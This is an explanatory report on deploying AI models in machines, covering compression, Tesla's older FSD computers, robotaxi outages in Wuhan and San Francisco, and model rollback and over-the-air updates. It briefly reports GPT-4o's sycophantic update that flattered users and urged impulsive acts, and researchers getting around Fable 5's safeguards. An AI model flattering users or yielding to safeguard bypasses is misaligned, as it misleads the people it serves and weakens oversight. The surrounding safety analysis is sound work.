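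Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as an instruction to a robot to hurt someone. These refusals depend on weights that compression changes, and how well they survive may depend on the data used during compression. Some pruning methods estimate a weight's importance from the model's response to a sample of text. If the sample contains no harmful requests, the method may remove weights that matter mainly for refusals. In distillation, a student model trained only on the teacher's answers to ordinary questions gets no examples of refusals to imitate.

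Good performance on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence that a compressed model still refuses harmful requests. Ahmad and colleagues asked about objects, gestures and people, so their results don't show whether the 4-bit Llama refuses harmful requests as reliably as the original. A developer could check this by sending the same harmful requests to both versions and comparing the refusals. The test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because compression could make a model refuse too often as well as too rarely.

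Whoever deploys a compressed model needs to test that version, preferably on the computer that will run it. The original developer can't always do this, because anyone who downloads the model can quantise it.

### Tesla's older computers

The provider of a hosted model can move it to newer processors without changing users' devices, but a carmaker has to fit each new model into computers it installed years earlier or replace those computers. Tesla has found this difficult.

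Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla promised that cars sold from 2019 onward had all the hardware needed for full self-driving, and it charged up to $15,000 for the FSD package. In April 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that cars with the older computer, Hardware 3, could not run FSD without supervision. Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026) estimates that this affects about 3.5 million cars, or 40% of all Teslas on the road.

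Musk gave memory bandwidth as a main reason. Hardware 3 reads 48 GB per second and its successor, Hardware 4, reads 384 GB, according to the Chinese car site 新浪汽车's *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了！民间大神手动把特斯拉HW3硬件升到HW4* (2026). In December Musk said the gap should have been only threefold and blamed a fault in a part of the chip that another company designed, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

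Quantisation alone is unlikely to close an eightfold gap. If a model on Hardware 4 used 8-bit weights, converting them to 4 bits would halve the data. The model would also need only a quarter as many weights for Hardware 3 to read them equally often.

Tesla made a smaller model, FSD v14 Lite, by distilling the Hardware 4 version. EVwire quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software, as saying the company adapted it to the older cars' cameras as well as their computer. Elluswamy also said the update significantly improved safety. Drivers still have to supervise it.

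Tesla released the update widely on 21 July 2026. Within two weeks, a growing number of owners reported overheating warnings, and some reported failed computers, according to Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite tied to rising HW3 computer failures, owners report* (2026). ArenaEV describes owners' logs with circuit-board temperatures of 90 to 96°C, along with throttling and unexpected braking. These reports can't show how common the failures are or whether the update caused them, since summer heat and ageing parts could also contribute. Still, a model that fits into memory can overload a computer's cooling if it keeps the processor busier than earlier versions did.

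Electrek reported that in August an owner posted a video of a car running v14 Lite that drove over a log at 32 miles per hour without braking. The video doesn't show whether compression was responsible. Running the larger Hardware 4 model on the same recording would help show whether that model would have braked.

Tesla offered owners either a discount on a new car if they traded in the old one, or a replacement computer and cameras, but gave no price or date for the replacement. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company skipped a question about upgrades in October. At a shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk agreed that owners who had paid upfront for FSD could transfer it to a new car and get a discount, but did not say how large the discount would be, when it would start or who would qualify.

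Replacing the hardware appears technically possible. In August a private team said it had installed a Hardware 4 computer in a 2022 Model 3. Adapters let the team keep the camera cables, but all the cameras needed replacing because the old ones had 1.2 megapixels and the new ones have 5. The car could drive and its first new camera worked, but this doesn't yet prove that FSD would run properly. Axios cites an analyst's estimate that the conversion would cost $3,000 to $5,000 per car, or $3 billion to $5 billion for a million cars.

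Other carmakers may face the same problem. Cars last about 13 years on average, while phones and laptops become outdated after perhaps five, Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios. A carmaker that keeps supporting old computers has to develop and test a separate model for them. When Tesla sought approval in Europe, it submitted only Hardware 4, according to Dutch regulatory documents described in UA.News' *Tesla did not answer shareholders about possible free HW3 upgrade*.

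### Chips with fixed weights

Taalas builds the weights into the chip's circuits during manufacturing, which makes the model even harder to replace. Its first chip, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The same circuits store the weights and multiply by them, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory.

Taalas announced in February 2026 that the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, nearly ten times as many as the fastest competing system. To match that speed, an ordinary processor that had to read 8 billion 3-bit weights for every token would need a memory bandwidth of 51,000 GB per second, more than six times the B100's.

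Taalas measured the speed in its own laboratory. It also measured one of the NVIDIA GPUs in its comparison, but took the figures for three other companies' chips from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. CNX Software (2026), a technology news site, got about 15,000 to 16,000 tokens per second on typical questions in the public demonstration. Those figures came from the demonstration's own display, so they aren't an independent measurement.

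Users can still change how much text the model considers at once, and they can add low-rank adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts the output of the fixed ones. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter can connect the same inputs and outputs through 16 intermediate values, which takes about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many. An adapter can change the model's behaviour and might weaken its refusals, so developers need to test each one together with the fixed weights.

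Replacing the model itself requires a new chip. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) reports that Taalas changes two metal layers in the design for each new model and can deliver working cards two months after receiving the weights. A data centre can swap the cards in its servers, but a robot maker would have to recall its robots or send technicians to them. However, the fixed weights would be safe from a faulty or malicious wireless update.

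The HC1 is designed for data centres, not robots. One card uses about 200 watts, more than a Jetson Thor at its full rating, and ten cards make up a 2,500-watt server. The chipmaker AMD has since bought Taalas, according to a Russian news report, *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). When it announced the deal in August, AMD (2026) said it planned to combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs, which are also data-centre products.

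## What a machine does when its connection fails

A machine that loses its connection can carry on with whatever its own computer can do, or it can enter a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping. An onboard model makes the first option possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a robotaxi that drives itself may still need a network to get help from staff. Stopping can be dangerous, especially when many machines do it at once. Many robotaxis stopped at once and blocked traffic in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, in March 2026.

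### Detecting the loss

A machine can only infer that its connection has failed from the fact that messages have stopped arriving. Engineers therefore make the server send a short message, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals. The machine's software treats the connection as lost after it misses a certain number of heartbeats in a row.

With a lower limit on consecutive missed heartbeats, a machine detects a lost connection sooner but raises more false alarms. Suppose the server sends ten heartbeats a second and the network loses 1% of them at random. If the limit is three, the machine detects a real loss in about 0.3 seconds. But three heartbeats in a row will go missing by chance about once every 28 hours on one machine, or once every 17 minutes across a fleet of 100. A limit of five makes these false alarms 10,000 times rarer and adds only 0.2 seconds. Real networks often lose many messages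 together, for instance when a car enters a tunnel, so designers need measurements of actual outages to set the limit.

When a car stops receiving heartbeats, its software can't determine from that alone whether the car's radio, the mobile network or the operator's server has failed. A broken radio affects one car, while a server failure can cut off the whole fleet.

### Deciding how long to wait

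How long a machine can keep working after its connection fails depends on what it uses the connection for. A robot arm that gets its movements from an edge server can only finish its current action chunk, which lasts at most one second for π0. A robotaxi with its driving model on board can continue until it needs help.

Some robots fall between these cases. Liu, Ohsita and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity*, studied robots that get a destination from a model in the cloud and plan the path there themselves. As with action chunks, the next instruction has to arrive before the robot finishes the current one. The researchers call the time the robot must allow for this the request-response window:

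window = upload time + predicted inference time + download time + margin for error

The software predicts inference time from previous requests, giving more weight to recent ones, and widens the margin if its predictions have been inaccurate. It also uses a map of signal strength to choose where the robot should send its request.

Suppose a robot has to cover 10 metres at half a metre per second, the last 4 metres have no signal, and the window is five seconds. The robot will lose the signal after 12 seconds, so it must send its request within the first seven seconds, or 3.5 metres. If it sends the request later, the answer will arrive while the robot is out of range.

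Liu and colleagues tested the method in simulation, using signal strengths measured in a building. The method completed more tasks and had fewer failed requests than the other methods they tried. But it needs a signal map in advance and can't predict a failure of the whole network.

### Stopping, pulling over or carrying on

A car that meets a situation it can't handle can request remote assistance as well as enter a minimal risk condition, according to AVSC (2023), an industry group that publishes safety guidance. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere offers guidance but does not control the vehicle directly. If the connection fails, the car loses that guidance. Losing the connection during remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes, leaves the car without a driver.

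"Minimal risk" means the lowest risk the machine can achieve in the circumstances, which may still be high. The table compares three responses for a car and one for a civilian drone.

| Response | What the machine needs | Main hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Working brakes | Other vehicles hit it from behind; it blocks traffic and emergency services |
| Pull over | Working sensors and steering, and a free space | A collision while changing lanes; there may be nowhere to park |
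| Complete the trip | A fully working on-board system | The car meets a situation it can't handle, and nobody can help or tell it to stop |
| Return to the launch point (drone) | Its own position, enough battery and a clear route | A collision on the way back; an empty battery |

Stopping in the lane requires the least from the car, so it may be the only option if the sensors or steering have failed. It is most dangerous on a fast road. A driver travelling at 80 kilometres per hour needs about 70 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking. On a bend or behind a lorry, the driver may not see a stationary car until it is less than 70 metres away. The stopped car's passengers are also at risk, whether they stay inside or get out.

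Pulling over avoids most of this danger, but the car has to keep driving until it finds a space. An elevated road may not have a hard shoulder, and if dozens of cars pull over in the same area, they may run out of places to park.

A car that loses only its connection can often finish its trip, which disrupts the passenger least. But it may reach a police roadblock or a flooded street that it can't handle, and would then have to stop without help. The operator can limit this risk by programming cars without a connection to finish the current trip and accept no new ones.

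The engineering association SAE International divides driving automation into numbered levels. At level 3, the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. At level 4, the system must also be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues for a stricter definition of this condition, with a minimum standard that a stop has to meet. If a car waiting for remote assistance just pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, he considers level 3 arguably the better classification.

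### How civilian drones return

A drone that loses its connection can't just wait in the air, because hovering drains its battery. Many civilian drones therefore have a return-to-home function, which usually relies on satellite navigation and conventional software rather than AI. The drone records its position at take-off. If the control signal disappears for a few seconds, the drone climbs to a preset height, flies back in a straight line and lands. The pilot can usually take over again if the signal returns.

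The drone can hit a crane or building on its route if the preset height is lower than the obstacle. A very high setting can bring the drone closer to aircraft. The launch point may also no longer be suitable, for example if the pilot launched from a boat that has since moved.

Wind affects how much battery a drone needs to get back. Suppose it flies at 15 metres per second in still air and travels 2 kilometres with a 10-metre-per-second wind behind it. The outward flight takes 80 seconds, but the return against the wind takes 400. The drone's software therefore has to compare the remaining charge with the energy needed for the return, rather than with the energy used so far.

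Landing immediately uses less battery than returning to the launch point, but the drone may come down on a road, on water or on people. Landing may be the only choice if the drone loses satellite navigation as well as its control signal, because it can no longer find its launch point. Jamming can block both signals, which is a particular problem for military drones.

### The Wuhan outage

The Chinese internet company Baidu operates hundreds of robotaxis in Wuhan under the name Apollo Go. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of them stopped in traffic, some in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Police put the start at 20:57, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Reuters reported the next day that a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected. A later article on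 the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a range of 80 to 100.

One passenger's screen displayed a message that the driving system had malfunctioned and staff should arrive in five minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. Nobody came, and the passenger, who pressed the SOS button and was told staff were on their way, got out alone. The doors worked, but other passengers were afraid to leave because traffic was passing on both sides.

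Some passengers waited much longer, up to two hours according to Gioino (2026) in *“萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the app still listed trips as running normally and that passengers could not reach customer service for long periods. According to 凤凰网, neither the SOS button nor the phone in the back of the car brought effective help, and traffic police eventually freed the passengers.

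Internet Info Agency and 凤凰网 also reported rear-end collisions, which 凤凰网 attributed to drivers who could not avoid the stationary cars in time. Police said there were no injuries, which could be consistent with minor collisions. The reports don't establish how many collisions there were.

### What is known about the cause

On 1 April police said that a preliminary investigation pointed to a "system malfunction", but they did not identify the system. Reuters reported that the investigation was continuing. In mid-July *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026) still described the police's conclusion as provisional, and no more detailed official finding appears to have followed.

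Press reports offer a more specific explanation. On 2 April, Internet Info Agency cited experts who thought a break in communication was probably the main cause. On 9 July, 凤凰网 stated as fact, without giving a source, that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made them stop where they were.

So many cars stopping together suggests a shared cause. If each of 500 cars independently broke down for ten minutes once a month, an average of about 0.1 cars would be stopped at any moment. For 100 to be stopped at once by coincidence would be practically impossible.

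A lost connection to the cloud is one possible shared cause, but a faulty software update or incorrect data from a server could also have stopped the cars while the connection was working. Baidu's records could help distinguish these explanations. If a lost connection was the cause, the cars' logs should have a gap in messages from the cloud just before the cars stopped.

If the account by 凤凰网 is correct, the cars had a local response to a lost connection, and it worked as programmed. The problem was the response itself, which was to stop in place, even on an expressway. 김 cites an analysis by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, according to which stopping can be the right choice for one car but can create a new hazard when dozens of cars do it together.

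### Suspension and return of service

Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that Apollo Go had suspended its service throughout Wuhan. The government then stopped issuing new licences for level 4 vehicles nationwide and told local authorities to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The decision also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide. Companies could no longer enlarge their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities.

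Reports differ on when service in Wuhan resumed. 凤凰网 wrote on 9 July that most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks. Six days later, 김 wrote that Baidu was bringing the service back in stages. Both could be accurate if Baidu had restarted only a few cars or began restarting them between the two reports. On 23 July, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China was again authorising robotaxis after a suspension of several months.

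### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Many robotaxis from Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo stopped at intersections or in the middle of them. One resident saw five crowding the intersection outside his apartment, and the driver picking him up had to swerve around them.

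Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Occasionally, a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it should go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a blackout, but that the blackout caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

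By Waymo's account, the problem was a shortage of available staff rather than a lost connection, but a car waiting for an answer would have been stuck in either case.

Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in groups. A company spokesperson told Fortune that most passengers' trips had finished before the cars parked or returned.

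### How the backlog can grow

Waymo later told US Senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines (Thubron, *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*). They serve the whole fleet, which Cyprus Mail put at more than 2,500 cars in December. That is about one assistant for every 36 cars, which can be enough if only a few cars need help at once.

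Suppose 70 assistants each take two minutes to handle a request, so together they can answer 35 requests a minute. On a normal day with ten requests a minute, almost every car gets an immediate answer. If a blackout adds another 40 requests a minute, the total rises to 50 and the queue grows by 15 a minute.

| Minutes since the increase | Requests waiting | Waiting time for a new request |
|---|---|---|
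| 5 | 75 | 2.1 minutes |
| 10 | 150 | 4.3 minutes |
| 20 | 300 | 8.6 minutes |

In practice, the queue would grow more slowly over time, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. The queue would also outlast the blackout. If the blackout ended after 20 minutes and requests fell back to ten a minute, the assistants would need another 12 minutes to clear the queue.

Waymo's post doesn't give the number of requests the cars sent or how long each took to handle. Spread evenly over six hours, 7,000 crossings would be about 19 a minute. The assistants in the example could handle that even if every crossing needed a confirmation, so the overload probably came from short peaks, longer handling times or both. The 7,000 also excludes cars that got stuck and never crossed.

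The order in which assistants answer also matters. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant clears a car to go while another waiting robotaxi is in front of it, neither moves. An operator can avoid this by treating the cars at an intersection as a group and clearing the one in front first.

Before Waymo published its account, Smith suggested that the blackout might have disabled the mobile network, or that the cars' own software might have rejected the assistants' suggestions as unsafe. The backlog Waymo describes makes these explanations less necessary, but it doesn't rule out that they contributed.

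### Criticism and Waymo's reply

Phil Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. In the queue example, each minute of delay adds 15 waiting cars, so an earlier suspension could have left far fewer cars waiting, provided they could get off the road without help.

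Koopman was more concerned about an earthquake, which could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking roads that emergency services need. He told Cyprus Mail that regulators should require proof that operators can handle an earthquake.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and has advised the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the purpose of remote staff is to be there when the car does not respond as it should. She wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have a backup for a catastrophic failure. Both experts also want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size.

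Waymo replied that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It said it was adapting the requests to its current fleet size and giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and cooperation with the city.

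In the queue example, this change would help if the cars could handle 60% of the extra cases themselves. Requests would fall from 50 to 26 a minute, below the assistants' capacity. Without the change, Waymo would need 100 assistants to keep up with all 50. The change would also mean that people check fewer crossings, including some where police officers are directing traffic by hand.

Waymo's reply addresses the criticism about dark traffic lights better than the one about earthquakes. An earthquake could also damage roads and cut off the mobile network, in which case a faster queue would not help. Smith and fellow scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and overstretched vehicle-retrieval crews.

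### China's mandatory standard

According to 凤凰网, the version of China's new safety standard for automated driving that its drafters completed on 16 June 2026 requires the on-board system to carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The system may not leave the problem to the remote staff.

The government issued the standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. These dates come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose author compiled it with language models and warns that it is not authoritative. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) also gives 1 July as the starting date. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles with level 3 or level 4 systems, but not automated parking. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024,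 which already had requirements for what a vehicle does when it can't continue driving normally (Code of China, *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle*, 2024).

TechNode reports that the final text is public and includes requirements for remote assistance. According to a machine-translated summary on the investment site Webull, the text also specifies when a system must start a minimal risk strategy and how to carry it out. Neither summary repeats the June clause on lost communication, so the final wording may differ.

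Much will depend on what counts as a "reasonable" strategy. If the lost-connection account of Wuhan is correct, those cars already responded without remote help by stopping in place, so a rule that only required a local response would not have prevented the outage.

Another part of the standard, which may be stricter, requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Such a driver would not stop in the fast lane of an expressway because a phone had lost its signal, so this requirement could rule out an automatic stop in place after a lost connection when the car can still drive to a safer spot.

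### Rules for remote staff

Some Chinese cities also regulate how many people must supervise the cars. Shanghai's rules, which took effect on 30 October 2026, require one remote safety officer per driverless test or demonstration vehicle by default, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. With approval, one officer may be responsible for up to three vehicles. If a car gets stuck, the operator must send staff to it within 15 minutes. Jiangmen, in southern China, requires at least one officer for every three vehicles.

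At Shanghai's ratio of one safety officer per three cars, a fleet of 2,500 would need about 833 officers if every car were on the road, roughly 12 times the number of assistants Waymo has on duty. The jobs differ somewhat, since a safety officer supervises particular cars while Waymo's assistants answer requests from any car. Still, Shanghai's ratio leaves much more capacity for an event that affects many cars at once. The 15-minute rule could be harder to meet, because in an outage like the one in Wuhan, an operator would have to send staff to 100 places through traffic jams caused by its own cars.

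French guidance puts more emphasis on evidence. DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), from a department of the transport ministry, covers vehicles that operate on a fixed route or in a fixed area. If such a system relies on remote intervention to be safe, the operator must include that intervention in its safety demonstration, which must consider the driving situations the system may encounter. For a robotaxi company, one such situation could be a citywide blackout in which hundreds of cars request help.

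The UK's Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, has treated remote assistance and remote driving separately. In its advice on remote driving, it proposes a licence for companies whose staff drive vehicles from a distance. Applicants would need a safety case and would have a duty of candour, which means being open with the regulator. Driving a vehicle remotely without a licence would be a criminal offence.

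After the blackout, California's two robotaxi regulators said they were looking into it. One of them, the Department of Motor Vehicles, told Cyprus Mail it was writing rules to make sure remote drivers "meet high standards for safety, accountability and responsiveness".

International and industry standards can fill some of the gaps, although companies don't have to follow them unless a law or contract requires it. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025) sets performance requirements and tests for the remote support of slow level 4 vehicles on fixed routes. In this standard, "remote support" includes both giving the vehicle information and temporarily driving it. In August, AVSC (2026) published guidance on how to train remote assistants and assess their work. Better training could increase capacity without adding staff. In the San Francisco example, if assistants had needed one minute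 per request instead of two, together they could have answered 70 a minute, and the queue would not have formed.

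## Replacing, rolling back and withdrawing a deployed model

The provider of a hosted model can replace or withdraw it for all users within about a day, because it controls every copy. The publisher of a downloaded model can release a new version but can't recall the old one. The maker of an embedded model can often send over-the-air updates, but each machine has to connect, check the update and reach a safe state before installing it. These updates can also spread faults. In October 2025, one caused some Jeep Wranglers to lose drive power on the road.

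### Rolling back a hosted model

A hosted model may run on thousands of servers, but the provider manages them as one system. When the provider loads new weights onto the servers, users get the new model without installing anything.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

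By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This was a quick way to reduce the problem because it did not require changing the model's weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The faulty version had been in general use for about four days, and OpenAI took roughly half that time to recognise the problem.

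OpenAI had tested the update beforehand, but a trial on a small group can miss problems that nobody is looking for. The automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users in the trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway.

The cause was also hard to see in advance. In its early assessment, OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which can favour agreeable answers.

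OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company had not announced the GPT‑4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even small changes, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, and to let volunteers try some updates first.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

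Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a US government order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that day. It prohibited all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

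The order did not cover US citizens, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it. It said weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that such a narrow flaw should not lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. This account comes from Anthropic, which lost the use of its product and says the government gave no details of the security concern in its letter.

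The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access had returned worldwide. Mythos 5 came back in stages, starting with a set of US organisations.

Users got the service back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had added to check requests and block dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead.

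A robot that used Fable 5 to plan its work would have lost its planner that Friday evening, even with a working network connection. Designers who rely on a hosted model therefore need a local fallback for withdrawals as well as outages. The fallback may have to run for much longer after a withdrawal than during an outage, since Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly 19 days.

### Why a publisher can't recall downloaded weights

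If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people in many countries could have saved copies on their own computers by the time the order arrived. Anthropic could have deleted the original download, but the copies would have kept working. Marketing AI Institute quotes the commentator Roetzer making the same point about the GPT-4o update, that with an open-source model "you can't roll these things back".

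A publisher can still post a corrected version, warn users and ask other websites to remove the old files. It can also change the licence for future downloads, but it can't make anyone delete an old copy.

Many copies also differ from the original because users have compressed the weights or trained them further for a particular task. Correcting the original doesn't correct these versions. Someone has to repeat the compression or training with the new weights, and whoever made a popular variant may have lost interest in it.

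An app that contains a model can be easier to change. The developer can send a new version through an app store, or require authorization from a server before the app runs. This gives the developer control over the app but not over weights that a user has saved separately and can run with other software.

Users also benefit from this lack of control. A company that has built a product around a downloaded model doesn't risk suddenly losing it, and a researcher can repeat an experiment years later with identical weights. Users of a hosted model can rely on a particular version only as long as the provider keeps it running.

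If a robot maker builds published weights, such as π0's, into its products, the publisher cannot update the robots. The robot maker can update them only if it included an update system.

### How an over-the-air update works

A careful OTA update of an embedded model has eight steps:

1. The manufacturer packages the new weights with the software that runs them. It also lists which computers can use the package and which versions of other software they need.
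2. The manufacturer signs the package. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and uses a secret key to create a digital signature for it. Each machine has a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them.
3. The manufacturer sends the package to a small group of machines and watches for problems before sending it to more.
4. Each machine downloads the package, calculates the hash again and checks the signature. It also checks that the package is meant for its type of computer. If any check fails, the machine discards the package.
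5. The machine writes the package to a spare memory slot. The old version stays in the other slot and continues to run.
6. Once the machine is in a safe state, it restarts from the new slot.
7. The new version tests itself. For example, it can process a few stored camera images and compare its outputs with the expected ones.
8. If the tests succeed, the machine keeps the new version. If they fail, or if the new version doesn't report success within a set time, the machine restarts from the old slot.

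The size of the trial group in step 3 determines which faults the manufacturer is likely to notice. If a fault shows up in a share p of machines during the trial, the chance of seeing it at least once among n machines is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In a trial on 100 machines, the manufacturer has an 87% chance of seeing a fault that affects one machine in 50, but only a 10% chance of seeing one that affects one in 1,000. It would need about 3,000 machines for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault. The trial also has to cover the conditions in which the fleet works, because a trial in California in July won't reveal a fault that appears only on icy roads.

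A spare slot takes up storage. The 7-billion-weight model from the earlier example needs 3.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, so two slots need 7 GB. Downloading one copy over a mobile connection of 20 megabits per second takes about 23 minutes. Manufacturers can shorten the download by sending only the parts that have changed. This works well for many programs but may save little for a model, because further training can change most of the weights slightly. An adapter, which leaves the original weights fixed, is much smaller.

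Some computers have no room for a spare slot. Uptane, an open standard for securing software updates in vehicles, recommends that such a computer save a copy of its working software elsewhere before an update, for instance on the car's main computer, so that it can restore the copy if the installation fails.

The self-test in step 7 can show that the new model loads and gives the expected outputs for the stored images. It may miss a fault that appears only when the car is moving, or one that takes hours to develop, such as the overheating that some Tesla owners reported after the FSD v14 Lite update.

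### Waiting for a safe state

A computer that is restarting can't control a machine. If a restart takes 40 seconds, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 556 metres in that time. Uptane's standard lists being parked and having a backup of the current software as examples of conditions that a vehicle should meet before installation.

Other machines need different conditions for an update. A drone should be on the ground with its rotors stopped. A robot arm should first put down whatever it is holding and lock its joints, because it could otherwise drop the load or sag when the motors lose their commands. All of them need enough battery power to finish the update.

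A parked vehicle isn't always ready to be updated. An ambulance between calls has to be ready to leave at once, and a car may be parked where its owner would not want to be stranded if the update failed. The manufacturer can let the user choose when to update, or wait until the vehicle is charging at its usual place.

A machine with a spare slot can download and store the new version while it works, so only the restart has to wait. The download can still make the running model miss deadlines if the two compete for memory bandwidth. The machine can avoid this by downloading slowly or at night.

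Withdrawing an embedded model requires similar care. A robotaxi operator that discovers a serious fault could order all its cars to stop using the model immediately, but they might then stop in traffic, as Baidu's did in Wuhan. If the fault is less urgent, the operator can let each car finish its trip and return to the depot. The choice depends on whether driving for another ten minutes is more dangerous than stopping immediately.

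### How Uptane divides signing authority

A manufacturer that can update every car over the air can damage them all as well as repair them, and so can anyone who gains control of the update system. If a single key could authorise updates for a million cars, its theft could put them all at risk.

Uptane reduces this risk by requiring approval from two separate repositories. The Image repository holds the software packages the manufacturer has approved. Staff manage it by hand and sign packages with keys kept offline, for example on a device in a safe. The Director repository selects which package each car should install. It has to respond to thousands of cars individually, so it runs automatically and keeps most of its keys online.

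A car's main computer compares the information from both repositories and installs a package only if they agree on its size and hash. Someone who stole the Director's online keys therefore could not make this computer accept a package the manufacturer had never approved.

Each repository also has four signing roles, with separate keys:

| Role | What it signs | What this helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
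| Root | The list of valid keys for all the roles | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The size and hash of each package | Installation of an altered package |
| Snapshot | A list of the files that the repository released together | Installation of incompatible versions |
| Timestamp | A notice of whether anything new is available | Concealment of a newer version |

The most important roles can require several people to sign. Uptane's deployment guide suggests that if eight administrators each hold a Root key, at least five should have to approve a change. For the Targets role in the Image repository, its example requires three keys out of four. A thief with one key could not approve anything alone, and the manufacturer could still sign if an administrator lost a key.

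The signed information also expires. The guide suggests expiry times of about a year for the Root role and a day for the other roles in the Director repository. If someone blocks news of an update from reaching a car and keeps sending it an old notice, the car can detect that the notice is out of date.

Suppliers can have their own signing keys. The company that makes a car's brake controller can sign its own software, and the carmaker can limit that company's key to brake software. Someone who stole the key could then not use it to sign steering software.

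This protection has gaps. A small computer in the car may lack the power to do all the checks, so Uptane allows it to check only the Director's signature on the package information. The standard also doesn't cover malicious code that gets into a package before signing. A valid signature shows that the manufacturer approved the package and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is safe or works properly.

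Recovering from a key theft can be slow. The manufacturer can use the Root role to cancel the stolen keys and issue new ones, but the guide recommends that owners also bring their cars to a dealer, because a computer that an attacker has already changed might falsely report that it has installed the repair.

### Blocking old versions without preventing rollback

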